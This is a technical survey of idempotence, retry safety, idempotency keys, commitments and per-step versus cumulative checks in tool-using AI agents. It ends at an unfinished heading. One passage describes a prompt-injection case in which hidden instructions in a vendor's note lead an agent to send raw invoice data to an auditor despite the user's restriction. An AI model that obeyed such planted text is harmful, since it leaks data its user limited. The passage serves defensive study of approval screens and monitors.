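# Idempotence and accumulated side effects in tool-using AI agents

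## Repeated actions, lasting effects and commitments

AI agents are programs in which a language model operates other software to do work such as sending email, booking rooms, paying invoices, opening support tickets and placing orders. These actions change things outside the conversation. An agent that carries out an action twice can leave two real effects, such as two charges on one customer's card. Repetition is harmless if the action is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice leaves the same state as doing it once. A series of actions can also leave the user with obligations that nobody chose, even if the user permitted each action. Analyzing this second problem requires an account of what it means to owe something, and computer scientists who study interacting programs have developed one under the name of commitments.

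### Agents, tools and harnesses

An agent works in a loop. The model reads an instruction, chooses a tool, reads the result and chooses again, until it stops. A tool is a function that an outside system provides to the model, such as a database query or a payment. Under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, each tool has a unique name and a description of its inputs, and the model can find and call tools without a human picking them.

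The model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. The harness detects the tool call, sends a request over the network to the service that runs the calendar or the card account, waits for the reply, and adds the reply to the model's context, which is the text the model can read. That reply is the model's only information about the outcome. Harnesses also retry failed calls and trim the context when it grows too long.

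A run is everything an agent does on one assignment, from receiving the instruction to giving its final report. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design as episodic: the agent receives a task, calls tools, returns an answer and then resets, discarding what it learned. External effects, meaning changes outside the agent's own context, persist after the reset, so a half-completed purchase is still half complete when the next run begins. Ding and colleagues argue that such effects must stay traceable to the records that authorised them.

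### What idempotence means

In mathematics, a function f is idempotent if f(f(x)) = f(x) for every x, so applying it a second time changes nothing. For example, taking the absolute value of −3 gives 3, and taking it again leaves 3 unchanged. Adding one is not idempotent, because each repetition increases the number. In software, x is the state of a service and f is an action on it.

Setting a customer-support ticket's status to "closed" twice has the same effect as setting it once, but adding the comment "Refund approved" twice leaves two copies of it on the ticket. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built LIMBO, a set of six simulated business services for testing agents, and classed adding a comment there as non-idempotent, along with sending an email and triggering a software deployment.

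The definition of idempotence concerns the state of the service, not its reply. MDN's *Idempotent*, a reference page for web developers, gives the example of sending the same request to delete a record twice. The first request typically returns a success code and the second returns "not found", but the record is gone after both. An agent that checks only the second reply could easily report that the deletion failed. The definition also excludes effects the client did not intend, so the deletion is still idempotent even though the server may log the time of every request.

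The equation applies only when nothing changes between the two requests. If the customer reopens the ticket in between, the second request closes it again, against the customer's wish. A sequence of idempotent steps also need not be idempotent as a whole. For example, an agent might update a customer record by copying the current address into the field for the previous address, then setting the current address to the new one. Each step can be repeated on its own without further effect. But if the agent repeats the whole sequence, the second pass copies the new address over the old one, which is lost.

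### Where repeats come from

A service may receive the same request several times even when the model called the tool only once. The lowest layer that can repeat a request is the network client, the library code that sends it. The Ruby client library from the payment company Stripe retries failed requests automatically, waiting longer each time, as Leach explains in *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*. The harness may also have its own retry rule. If the harness tries a call three times and the client makes three attempts each time, one tool call by the model can produce nine requests.

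Crashes can also cause repeated actions. Systems for long-running work often recover by replaying the program from its last saved point, which reruns any step whose completion had not been recorded. According to *Idempotency and retries*, in the documentation for Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, replay and retry can each run an operation more than once, and any side effect repeats on every run. Redelivery occurs after a request is sent, when the network or a message queue delivers it to the service twice. In Li's simulation of this fault, the agent receives an ordinary success message although the service has acted twice, so nothing in the reply prompts a check.

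A second agent can also repeat the first one's work. For example, two agents watching the same inbox may both answer the same customer. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which two independent executions act on a shared resource without observing each other. In its example, two coding agents publish incompatible updates from the same starting version.

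Finally, the model itself may repeat a tool call because the first call returned an error, the harness trimmed the record of it from the context, or the model misread the result. A better model can make fewer of these repeats, but it can't prevent those caused by a message queue.

### A timeout means "unknown"

Many repeats begin with a timeout, when the client stops waiting for a reply, but the request may still have succeeded. Leach separates three things that can go wrong with a request: the connection may never open, the server may break off midway, or the server may finish the job but the connection may drop before the reply gets back. A retry is certain to be safe only if the connection never opened. The same ambiguity arises in gRPC, a framework that programs use to call one another across a network. According to gRPC's *Status Codes*, an operation that changes the system's state may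 return a missed-deadline error even if it completed successfully.

A lost acknowledgement occurs when the action takes effect but the reply never reaches the agent. In a late commit, the client gives up while the request is still in flight, and the request takes effect afterwards. Li's services can produce both faults, as well as a timeout after which nothing ever happens, and the agent receives an identical message in all three cases. Trofimov and Novikov therefore allow three values for what an agent's software has observed about an attempt: confirmed, failed or unknown. "Unknown" describes only what the software has observed, since the payment itself has either happened or not.

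An agent that does not know whether its payment went through may pay twice if it retries, or leave the payment unmade if it moves on. The natural remedy is a read-back, a query that checks whether the earlier action took effect, but it will miss an action that commits after the query runs.

Without better information, a designer has to risk either duplicating an action or omitting it. At-least-once execution repeats an action until a confirmation arrives, which ensures that it takes effect but may duplicate it. At-most-once execution avoids duplicates by never repeating the action, so the action may never take effect. AWS offers both for single steps of a program. By default, it uses at-least-once execution and runs an interrupted step again on replay. In the at-most-once setting, the software waits until the start of the step is on record before running it, and after an interruption it raises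 an error instead of rerunning the step. AWS recommends at-least-once for operations that are safe to repeat, and at-most-once for charging a card or sending a one-off text message.

The at-most-once setting covers only a single attempt, so the developer must also turn off retries. In one place AWS describes that combination as running the step "exactly once end-to-end", but this overstates the guarantee. If the system crashes after recording the start but before sending the charge, the customer is not charged. Users normally want exactly-once success, in which every required effect occurs and none occurs more often than required.

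### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key is a label, usually a long random string, that a client sends with a request so that the service carries out that request at most once. This lets the client safely repeat an action that is not idempotent.

Suppose an agent has to charge a customer 80 euros for an invoice. The client generates a key, say K1, and sends the charge with K1 attached. No reply comes. The client sends the same request again, with the same key, and what happens next depends on how far the first attempt got. Leach goes through the cases:

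- If the first request never arrived, K1 is new to the service, which charges the card.
- If the first attempt broke off midway, the service picks up the work and completes it, or starts afresh if it had rolled everything back.
- If the charge went through and only the reply got lost, the service finds K1 on file and returns the stored result without touching the card.

The customer pays 80 euros each time, and the client never has to find out what went wrong.

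According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the service saves the first result for each key, whether success or failure, and returns it for every repeat, even if it was a server error. A retry after a saved error therefore cannot charge the customer twice, but it cannot make the charge succeed either. The service rejects a repeat whose parameters differ from the original's, so a client that mistakenly reuses K1 for 90 euros gets an error. The service can remove keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and it treats a request with a removed key as new.

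Each idempotency key identifies one intended action. If a customer owes 80 euros on each of two invoices, the two charges need separate keys even though the amounts match. If a client creates a new key when it retries a charge, the service treats the retry as a second purchase. Replay can cause the same problem, so AWS advises developers to generate the key in a step whose result the system stores. Otherwise, the replay produces a new key and a second charge.

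Idempotency keys help only where a service accepts them. The tool contract, which is what a tool guarantees about repeats, delays, read-back and reversal, covers whether it accepts keys. Under the standard contract in Li's simulated services, the tool for charging a card accepts a key, but the tool for sending an email does not.

### Effects that someone can take back, and effects that nobody can

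An effect is reversible if a later action can restore the earlier state. For example, an agent can move a calendar entry back to its old slot. An effect is compensatable if a later action can offset it without erasing it, the way a refund offsets a charge. It is irreversible if neither is possible.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, similarly sort tools into four types. Pure tools only compute, read tools read state without changing it, write tools make changes that someone can correct later, and destructive tools make irreversible changes because they delete data, reach other people or move money. The last two types are distinguished by their consequences rather than their mechanism. An email technically only adds a message to a mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipients have read it.

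Their scheme has no class for compensation and treats even a refund as destructive. The middle class, for actions that can be compensated, is worth keeping because so much ordinary commerce relies on refunds and cancellations, but it should be treated with some caution. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even after the agent has refunded the excess. Trofimov and Novikov add two cases in which compensation falls short. A traveller cancels a trip but still holds a non-refundable ticket, and a company withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it, which does not undo what the supplier did.

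Kovalenko and Redchych point out that reversibility and idempotence vary independently. Moving an event and cancelling an order are both idempotent, but in their scheme only the move is correctable. Creating an event and sending an email both create duplicates when repeated, but the user can delete the extra event and cannot unsend the extra email.

### The parts of a commitment

A commitment is something the agent or its user now owes another party, by promise, reliance or contract. For example, a supplier who acts on an offer has reason to expect something in return. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019) define a commitment as a debtor's promise to a creditor to bring about one thing if the creditor, or someone else, first brings about another.

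*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides this into six parts. A case from *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them. An assistant in a company's chat channel tells Alice that once the agenda is final, it will book a room named Maple for Friday.

| Part | Question | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor | Who owes? | The assistant |
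| Creditor | To whom? | Alice |
| Action | What? | Booking Maple for Friday |
| Condition | On what condition? | The agenda is final |
| Time window | Until when? | Before the meeting on Friday |
| Release | Who may call it off? | Alice, or anyone whom she or the operator's policy authorises |

Release is the least obvious of these. Under the rule that Wei and colleagues adopt, Alice's manager cannot cancel the booking by default, but a junior colleague can if Alice has named that colleague to decide. If someone merely reports that Alice no longer needs the room, that does not release the assistant from the commitment, and it should ask Alice.

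A commitment can end in several ways. The scheme in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has separate statuses for discharged, violated, cancelled, released and expired commitments. In this scheme, a commitment is discharged only after the party who asked for the work has verified the result, even if a message has already reported that the work is finished.

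An agent can make a commitment without explicitly promising anything. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, distinguished explicit commitments from implicit ones, and an example in *Tosca* (2017) shows how a routine business message creates a commitment. A merchant sends a customer a quote. If the customer pays within ten units of time, the merchant must ship within five units of the payment. The commitment expires if the customer pays too late, and the merchant violates it by shipping too late. Under such terms, permission to send quotes is also permission to create obligations to ship, even if nobody realized this.

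Agents also make it harder to tell who the debtor is. An assistant that tells its user "I'll remind you tomorrow" has made its own promise, with the user as creditor. In Tang and colleagues' account, an email that the assistant drafts in the user's name does not carry a commitment by the assistant. Once the email is sent, its recipient will expect the user to keep any promise in it, though whether the promise legally binds the user depends on the rules of contract formation.

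### Two routes to an unintended commitment

One way an agent can accumulate side effects is by repeating an action. Trofimov and Novikov describe a program that pays an invoice successfully but receives no acknowledgement, so it pays again and the supplier ends up with two payments. If the repeated action were a purchase order instead, the user would owe the price of two deliveries.

The other way side effects accumulate is stacking, which can happen without any fault. In another example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent plans a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Each booking fits the budget on its own and both calls succeed, but together they cost 1,600 euros. The software aborts the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user has spent 900 euros on a cancelled trip. Idempotency keys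 would not have prevented this, because the two requests were different and the agent sent each of them once.

Stacked actions form a commitment chain when together they create obligations that can't be seen in any one of them. Suppose a merchant's agent sends five customers a quote for the last unit in stock. Each quote passes when checked on its own against the stock list, but if all five customers pay in time, the merchant owes five units and has only one to ship.

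The evidence on repeated actions and unintended commitments comes from several sources. Formal arguments establish what an agent can guarantee when it cannot see the outcome of its request. Work on test design covers how to detect duplicate actions, which usually requires an effect ledger, a record kept outside the agent of every effect that actually occurred. In fault-injection experiments, researchers deliberately make tool calls fail and count what agents do next. In other experiments, they study the promises agents make, keep and drop. Further evidence comes from trials of prototype software that holds back, undoes or records effects, and from records of deployed tools, including reported incidents. Statutes and legal decisions establish when an agent's actions bind the person who uses it.

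## What can be proved about repeating an action

The oldest proof about unreliable messages concerns the two generals' problem, from 1975. Two armies camp in separate valleys outside a city and win only if they attack together. Their generals can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. If one general sends word to attack at nine, he can't rely on his colleague to attack until a confirmation comes back, and the colleague can't be sure that the confirmation got through.

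More confirmations can't guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some fixed plan did guarantee one, and take the plan that needs the fewest messages. The sender of the last message gets no reply to it, so he attacks whether or not it arrives. The plan has to work even if the enemy captures that messenger, so the other general must also attack without the message. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the choice of the shortest plan. Only a plan with no messages avoids this contradiction, and under that plan the generals never agreed on an hour.

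Messages between an agent and the service it calls can also get lost, but the agent needs less than the two generals, who must both be certain of each other by nine o'clock. An agent charging a card only needs the charge to happen exactly once, even if the service never receives confirmation that the receipt arrived. The proof rules out only shared certainty, so an exactly-once charge is still possible.

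Helland (2012), in *Idempotence Is Not a Medical Condition*, points out that sending a request makes the sender less certain whether the work has been done, because beforehand the sender can be confident that nobody has done it. Confirming a message takes another message, so nobody can guarantee that the last one is delivered.

### Who can recognize a duplicate

A network can discard the duplicate messages it creates itself, but Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) pointed out in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that applications must still check for duplicates. When an application gets no reply and sends its request again, the network treats the two requests as different messages and delivers both. Their example is a user who gets no response from a computer and logs in a second time. Only the application can recognize its own repeats, and the mechanism it uses to do so will also catch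 the network's copies. This is one case of their end-to-end argument, the principle that some functions can be complete only with the help of the programs at the two ends of a connection.

Saltzer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to acknowledgements. A receipt from the network shows that a message reached the other computer, but the sender needs the program that does the work to confirm that the work is done. That program may not be the one the sender contacted, because, as Helland notes, a service can hand the work to another service. For example, a tool server that passes emails to a mail provider might report success before the provider has sent anything.

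An agent's harness can recognize a copy that its own retry rule made. But when the model calls the email tool a second time, the harness receives a new tool call, which may be an accidental repeat or a request for a second email. The remedy in Helland's article is to give the work a name, and an idempotency key is such a name. Withdrawing a billion dollars becomes idempotent when the request is to process withdrawal XYZ for a billion dollars "if not already processed."

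### Outcomes that look the same

Li gives the agent's uncertainty an exact form. A write, meaning a request that changes something, has one of five hidden outcomes. It may be absent (it never happens), committed (it has happened), late (it will happen after the client has given up), partial (only part of it has happened) or duplicated (it has happened more than once). The agent sees only a response o, such as a timeout, and whatever it reads afterwards. Two outcomes s and s′ are observation-equivalent for o if

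P(o | s) = P(o | s′)

and every read made before the effect becomes visible returns the same result under both.

When a request to send an email times out, the error message is the same whether the email has gone out, is still on its way, or will never go out. An email that has gone out will eventually appear in the Sent folder. A late email won't appear while the request is in flight, or for some time afterwards if the folder updates slowly. Until it appears, the agent can't tell from the folder whether the email is late or will never go out.

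The agent can collect more evidence by reading, waiting or asking a person, or it can choose an action that is safe whichever outcome is true. Li proved one proposition about each approach.

### Why checking first is not enough

The proposition about evidence concerns a non-idempotent write without support for idempotency keys, such as sending an ordinary email, that times out at time t₀. Li compares an absent world, in which the request never takes effect, with a late world, in which it takes effect at t₀ + δ. The read lag λ is the time a new effect takes to appear in a query. A recovery policy is any rule for choosing the next action based only on what the agent has observed.

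The proposition is that if a policy completes the task in the absent world with probability one within time T, then for every δ > T + λ it produces a duplicate in the late world with probability one. The proof has four steps:

1. In the absent world, the original email never goes out. The policy can complete the task only by sending the email again, at some moment no later than t₀ + T.
2. In the late world, the original is still in flight at that moment, because δ is greater than T. It has had no effect that a read could show, so the agent has observed exactly the same things as in the absent world.
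3. The policy depends only on observations, so it sends the email again in the late world too.
4. At t₀ + δ the original goes out as well, and the recipient has two emails.

The proof covers every policy, so the limit also applies to a more capable model. The proof depends on fixing the policy and its deadline T before choosing the delay. An agent that checks the Sent folder ten times over an hour has a larger T, but a request that arrives after two hours still defeats it. Resending at random does not help either. By the same steps, a policy that resends within T with probability p in the absent world does so with probability p in the late world. Its chance of leaving the email unsent by the deadline in the absent world and its chance of duplicating it in the late world therefore add up to at least one.

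The agent can ask a person with access to the mail provider's queue to check whether the first attempt went through. It can also report the email as unconfirmed and stop. Stopping never causes a duplicate, but it leaves the email unsent if the first attempt failed.

### How long an agent would have to wait

Checking whether a request took effect works if the service guarantees that every request either takes effect or fails permanently within a known time Δ. After sending the request, the agent waits for Δ plus the read lag λ and then reads.

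In Li's simulated mail service, the Sent folder can lag by 120 seconds, and a late email goes out 90 seconds after the agent sends the request. Suppose the client times out after 30 seconds and the provider guarantees a Δ of 120 seconds.

| Seconds since sending | What happens | Sent folder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent sends the request | Empty |
| 30 | The client reports a timeout | Empty |
| 90 | The email goes out | Empty |
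| 150 | An agent that waited 120 seconds after the error looks | Empty |
| 210 | The folder catches up | Shows the email |
| 240 | The waiting rule allows the agent to look | Shows the email |

An agent that checks the folder at 150 seconds has waited the full documented lag, but it started counting at the error. The folder then shows only what had happened by second 30, so the agent resends the email and causes a duplicate. Li found agents doing this. If the folder is still empty at 240 seconds, the email has not gone out and never will, so resending is safe. For a post on the simulated version of the social network Weibo, whose listing lags by 180 seconds, the agent would have to wait 300 seconds.

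The rule takes Δ + λ for every uncertain write, and it requires a value for Δ, which few services publish. None of the tools in Li's simulation documents one. Guessing Δ leaves some risk if delays vary widely. In one of the simulated faults, delays range from 40 seconds to two hours, and a delay is equally likely to fall within any doubling in that range. The range contains about seven and a half doublings, the last of which runs from one hour to two, so an agent that waits a full hour would still miss about 13% of the late requests.

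### Why resending with the same key works

Li's other proposition relies on a guarantee from the service instead of evidence about the outcome. It assumes that the service executes each key at most once, returns the original outcome when a key is repeated, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. Under these conditions, an agent that resends with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement achieves exactly-once success in all five outcomes.

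Every copy of the request carries the same key, even if the network delivered it twice or it spent two hours in a queue, so at most one copy has an effect. The agent keeps sending the request until it receives an acknowledgement, so at least one copy has an effect.

If the mail tool in the timeline accepted keys, the agent could resend at second 31 without checking anything. The service would send that copy, and when the original arrived at second 90, the service would find its key already recorded and send nothing. The argument doesn't depend on Δ or λ, so the agent needs no information about delays.

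Real services may break several of these assumptions. The proof assumes that an acknowledgement means success, but Stripe may reply with a stored error, which it returns for every repeat of the request. The "at least one" half of the proof then fails. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, Stripe stores errors only once execution has begun, so a request that failed earlier, for example because the client had sent too many requests, can still succeed under the same key. After a stored error, the charge could go ahead only under a new key, and the agent would then need separate evidence that the first attempt had no effect.

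The service also needs a shared record of the keys. Large services spread requests over many servers, and Helland describes a case in which a retry reaches a different server from the original and the work happens twice. AWS's guidance for agent builders, *Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, recommends a database write that succeeds only if no record of the key exists yet, so that two simultaneous retries can't both create one.

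Finally, the service has to keep its record of keys for as long as the agent might retry. The last message in an exchange can always be lost, so the service cannot determine whether the agent has received its answer and stopped retrying. Complete safety would require storing every key forever, but services set a time limit instead.

### When a retry is justified

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, a test of how models respond to timeouts, state a rule for a single decision. Let a be the proposed retry, including its key if it has one. Let o be what the agent has observed, and c what the contract guarantees about evidence and repeats. W(o, c) is the set of all worlds that fit both. Then

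AdmitRetry(a; o, c) = ProtectedReplay(a, c) ∨ ∀w ∈ W(o, c) [Terminal(w) ∧ EffectFree(w)]

A retry is justified if its idempotency key prevents a second effect, or if the evidence proves that the original attempt has ended and left no effect. Evidence that the attempt has had no effect so far is not enough, because the attempt may still be running.

If the observation contradicts the contract, no world fits both, so W is empty. A statement about every member of an empty set is always true, so the formula would permit any retry. Liu and colleagues therefore require W to be nonempty, and a program must reject any such contradiction.

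Suppose a coding agent asks a service to publish a software release, gets a timeout, looks the release up and finds nothing. If the lookup can be out of date, three situations are consistent with what the agent has seen. This table, adapted from Liu and colleagues, gives the final number of releases, assuming the agent can't check again.

| Agent's choice | Original failed for good | Original still running | Original done but not yet visible |
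|---|---|---|---|
| Resend with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resend with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, or report the matter as unresolved | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop and report success | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Resending with a different key turns out well in one possible world, but the agent could not tell that it was in that world, so under the rule, the retry is unjustified even when it succeeds. Waiting and stopping leave the same number of releases, but an agent that stops has claimed success without enough evidence.

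A lookup can justify a retry without an idempotency key if it reads the service's own record of the request and distinguishes pending from failed work. In Liu and colleagues' simulator, the authoritative lookup returns "not executed" only after a final failure.

The standard for HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web services use, has a similar rule, which Nottingham quotes in a draft on retries. A client such as a browser must not automatically retry a request whose type is not idempotent unless it has some means of knowing that the particular request is idempotent. A proxy, which relays requests for other programs, must never automatically retry a request of such a type.

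### How a key loses its protection

An idempotency key protects only against copies of a request that carry the same key, so an agent that resends with a new key loses the protection. Li observed agents doing this, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old key. Adding a key to the retry doesn't help if the first attempt had none, because the original request may still arrive without one. Li suggests that the harness fix one key for each intended action and overwrite any other key the model supplies on a retry.

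The guarantee also doesn't cover a request whose parameters have changed. Stripe returns an error when a key is reused with different parameters, and an agent that avoids the error by picking a new key loses the protection against duplicates.

Keys also expire, and some services keep them for much less time than Stripe does. Chargebee, a subscription billing service, recognizes repeats for only 30 minutes. An agent that pauses overnight for its user's approval would miss that window. Expiry can cause a double charge even when the agent retries promptly. Suppose a charge gets stuck in a queue, and the agent resends it after one minute with the same key. The second copy goes through and charges the customer. If the original leaves the queue after 90 minutes, a service with a 30-minute window no longer has the key and charges the customer again.

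A service may also accept an idempotency key and ignore it. Li's simulated tool for social media posts has a field for a key, but only Mastodon honors it. A LinkedIn post with a key returns an ordinary success message, so the agent can learn only from the tool's description that the key does nothing there.

### Idempotent steps in a non-idempotent sequence

Repeating a whole sequence can do harm that repeating any single step would not, as in the earlier example of a customer's old and new addresses. Two variables are enough to cause the problem. If x and y both start at 0, running "set x to y; set y to 1" once leaves x = 0 and y = 1. Running it again leaves x = 1 and y = 1, so the sequence is not idempotent.

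Each step is idempotent on its own. As functions on the pair (x, y), the steps are f(x, y) = (y, y) and g(x, y) = (x, 1). Applying f twice still gives (y, y), and applying g twice still gives (x, 1). The whole sequence, h(x, y) = g(f(x, y)) = (y, 1), is not idempotent. Running it twice gives h(h(x, y)) = (1, 1), which equals h(x, y) only if y was 1 at the start.

*Proposed resolution for IDEMPOTENT issue*, a 1997 message by a member of the HTTP working group, makes the same point with three web resources. It defines a sequence as idempotent if rerunning all or part of it after a complete run never changes the result. Partial reruns matter because repeating only "set x to y" after a complete run also changes x to 1. The message warns that a sequence may not be idempotent if its result depends on a value that it later modifies. A warning about such sequences went into the web standard, in a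 passage that the programmer Ian Bicking quotes on his blog.

An agent can rerun a sequence when it starts over after a crash, or when the harness has trimmed the record of earlier steps from the agent's context. One solution is for the harness to read y once, save the value 0 and use it in every rerun. The sequence then becomes "set x to 0; set y to 1", which always ends in the same state. Giving each step its own key also works, as long as the second run reuses the first run's keys.

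Even a single step classed as idempotent can have additional side effects when repeated. The HTTP standard classes PUT, a request that stores a document at a given address, as idempotent. But the IETF, which maintains the standard, has discussed how retrying a PUT on a server with a versioning extension could have unexpected side effects. Similarly, saving a calendar event a second time may leave the calendar unchanged but send the guests another notification.

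### Duplicates in meaning

Suppose a support agent emails a customer, "We have approved your refund of 80 euros." The harness then trims the email from the context, so the model writes again, "Good news! Your 80-euro refund is on its way." The customer has received the same news twice and may expect a second refund.

An idempotency key cannot detect that two emails repeat the same action. If the emails carry different keys, the service treats them as separate requests and sends both. If they carry the same key, the service does not send the second, but only because the agent or the harness had already decided that the two emails were one action.

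Automatically generated idempotency keys can let a repeated action through or block an intended one. AWS recommends making the key a hash, or short fingerprint, of the workflow's ID, the task type and the request body, so that the same inputs always give the same key. This suits a program that resends stored text, but a language model may write new text on each attempt, and one changed word produces a new key. If a customer owes two identical charges within one workflow, both get the same key and the service carries out only one.

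A better key identifies the action's purpose, as "withdrawal XYZ" does. Before the model writes anything, the harness could build a key from the refund's case number and the type of notice, and so allow only one approval notice per case. This would stop the reworded email, but also a second copy that the customer had asked for. It would not stop a chat message with the same news unless the chat tool checked the same record. Someone has to decide, for each type of action, what counts as repeating it. Keys also would not enforce limits on totals, because ten different purchases are separate intended actions, each with a valid key.

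## Why checking each step misses what accumulates

The usual safeguard against unwanted actions is to have software or a person review each one before it happens. Even if the reviewer is right to approve every step of a run, the user can still end up with a total bill that nobody approved.

### Three contractors for one job

Suppose a user needs a roof repair and lets an agent reserve contractors' time, as long as no reservation has a cancellation fee above 200 euros. The agent reserves a slot with each of contractors A, B and C, and each reservation has a cancellation fee of 150 euros. The agent then signs B's quote. The roof needs only one contractor, so the user has to cancel on A and C and, if the fees are legally valid, owes them 300 euros in total.

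| Step | What a reviewer of that step sees | Fees the user can no longer avoid | Fees if the user hires nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hold with A | One hold, fee under 200 euros | 0 | 150 |
| 2. Hold with B | One hold, fee under 200 euros | 150 | 300 |
| 3. Hold with C | One hold, fee under 200 euros | 300 | 450 |
| 4–6. Calls with A, B and C | A free calendar entry each time | 300 | 450 |
| 7. Sign B's quote | One quote at an acceptable price | 300 | No longer possible |

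The 300 euros become unavoidable at step 3, before anyone has paid anything, because hiring one contractor saves only that contractor's fee. A check on payments would find nothing until the invoices arrived. A reviewer who noticed the problem at step 7 could not solve it by rejecting the quote, because a user who hires nobody owes all three fees. The calls are free, but A and C now expect to hear about a job that has gone to B, and the promises made to them are also obligations.

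An omission can have the same result. If the contractors waived the fee for any hold released within a day, the user would owe 300 euros only because the agent never released two of the holds. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) argues that guard models, which screen agents' actions, must check for required actions that an agent failed to take as well as forbidden ones that it took.

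### Limits on actions and limits on totals

A cap of L on each action permits a total of nL over n actions, so the 200-euro cap permits fees of 600 euros on three holds and 2,000 euros on ten. Lowering the cap to 20 euros would keep ten holds within 200 euros, but it would block a single 150-euro hold that the user would accept, and the system would still have to count the holds to stop at ten. A check based only on the proposed action must either block a 150-euro hold every time or permit it every time, so a limit on the total requires a check that also uses a record of earlier actions in the run.

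*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives two rules for a team whose agents transfer money. The per-transfer rule depends only on the amount in the request. The budget rule also depends on how much the team has spent in the past 24 hours, which the request doesn't contain.

Gates are programs that allow or block an agent's action before it happens. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proved that, given reliable facts about each action, a gate can enforce a rule without blocking compliant behavior exactly when every violation occurs at some definite action and the gate remembers enough to recognize that action. To enforce a daily cap c on transfers to each recipient, the gate needs a running total for each recipient and day, and it blocks a transfer of v if that total plus v exceeds c.

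The counter also has to cover the right total. In the roof example, a cap of 200 euros per contractor would block nothing, because each contractor's counter would stand at 150. A counter that restarts with every run would also fail if the agent placed the holds on three different days. Ding and colleagues argue more broadly that designers can reason about one run at a time only if nothing from earlier runs can influence or authorize later actions.

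Ray's result also means that a gate cannot enforce some rules at all. For example, it cannot enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, because blocking actions after the payment cannot produce the confirmation. For the same reason, a gate could not have made the agent release the two unwanted holds.

*StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that inspects each tool call together with its context. The model missed 268 risks, and the paper attributes 47 of these misses to risks being spread over several steps. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on email, calendar and ticket tasks and found unauthorized changes in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. However, each of those changes was forbidden in itself, so the figure does not measure how often permitted steps add up to harm.

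### What a human reviewer needs to see

People who approve actions one at a time face the same problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are allowed, and the file name looks ordinary.

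Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, plus the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
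| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers the exact details of the action, the user's restriction and the log. Stating the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the true effect could be zero. When a violation depended on several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two screens. They might do worse in ordinary work, where unsafe requests are rare and people get used to clicking "approve".

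Software can keep a record of earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files came from which data. It detected 69 of 80 violations that were visible only in combination with earlier steps, and 16 without its record of those steps.

### Pending and uncertain effects count as spent

A check that tracks earlier actions in a run can still undercount if it records only completed ones. Peng and Wu give the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits. Two agents each request a transfer of one credit at the same moment. Both checks read a total of 9, so both transfers pass and the team has spent 11. In a test with 256 competing transfers and a budget for 50, checks of this kind let about 80 through. Peng and Wu's prototype, which ties each check to the transfer it authorizes, let through exactly 50.

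Lost replies cause a similar error. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a coordinating agent with authority for two payments, which gives one each to workers A and B. The authority is then overspent as follows:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends a payment request, and the reply gets lost.
3. The software managing the workers times out, assumes that A has failed and returns A's unit to the coordinator.
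4. B receives the returned unit and makes another payment.
5. A's original payment completes, which makes three.

The refund in the third step is unsafe because even a long timeout doesn't prove that the payment failed. Idempotency keys don't help either, since each of the three payments has its own key. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the money charged until there is proof of what happened. Their accounts always satisfy

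available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Credit in transit is moving between agents, and reserved credit is set aside for a request that hasn't been sent. Quarantined credit is held for a sent request whose outcome is unknown. Committed credit has covered a confirmed effect. Forfeited credit is permanently written off because nobody could resolve the case. Quarantined credit becomes available again only if the receiving service proves that it never accepted the request and never will, or if a receipt shows that the request used less credit than was set aside.

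Suppose the roof owner allows 300 euros for cancellation fees. A confirms its hold, which uses 150 euros, and the request to B times out. The software reserves the other 150 euros for B's possible fee, so it refuses a hold with C, even though B may never have received the request. This can leave part of the allowance unused, but the confirmed fees plus the largest possible fees from uncertain requests can never exceed it.

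That guarantee holds only if every action that costs money passes through the controlled gateway with a known maximum charge. If the agent overlooked the cancellation fee in a contractor's terms, the software would enter the hold at zero, and its accounts would be consistent but wrong. Zhu and Wang checked the design with proofs, automated exploration of possible event sequences, and crash tests on a local database. They did not test it with live agents or real payment services.

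### When agents delegate to other agents

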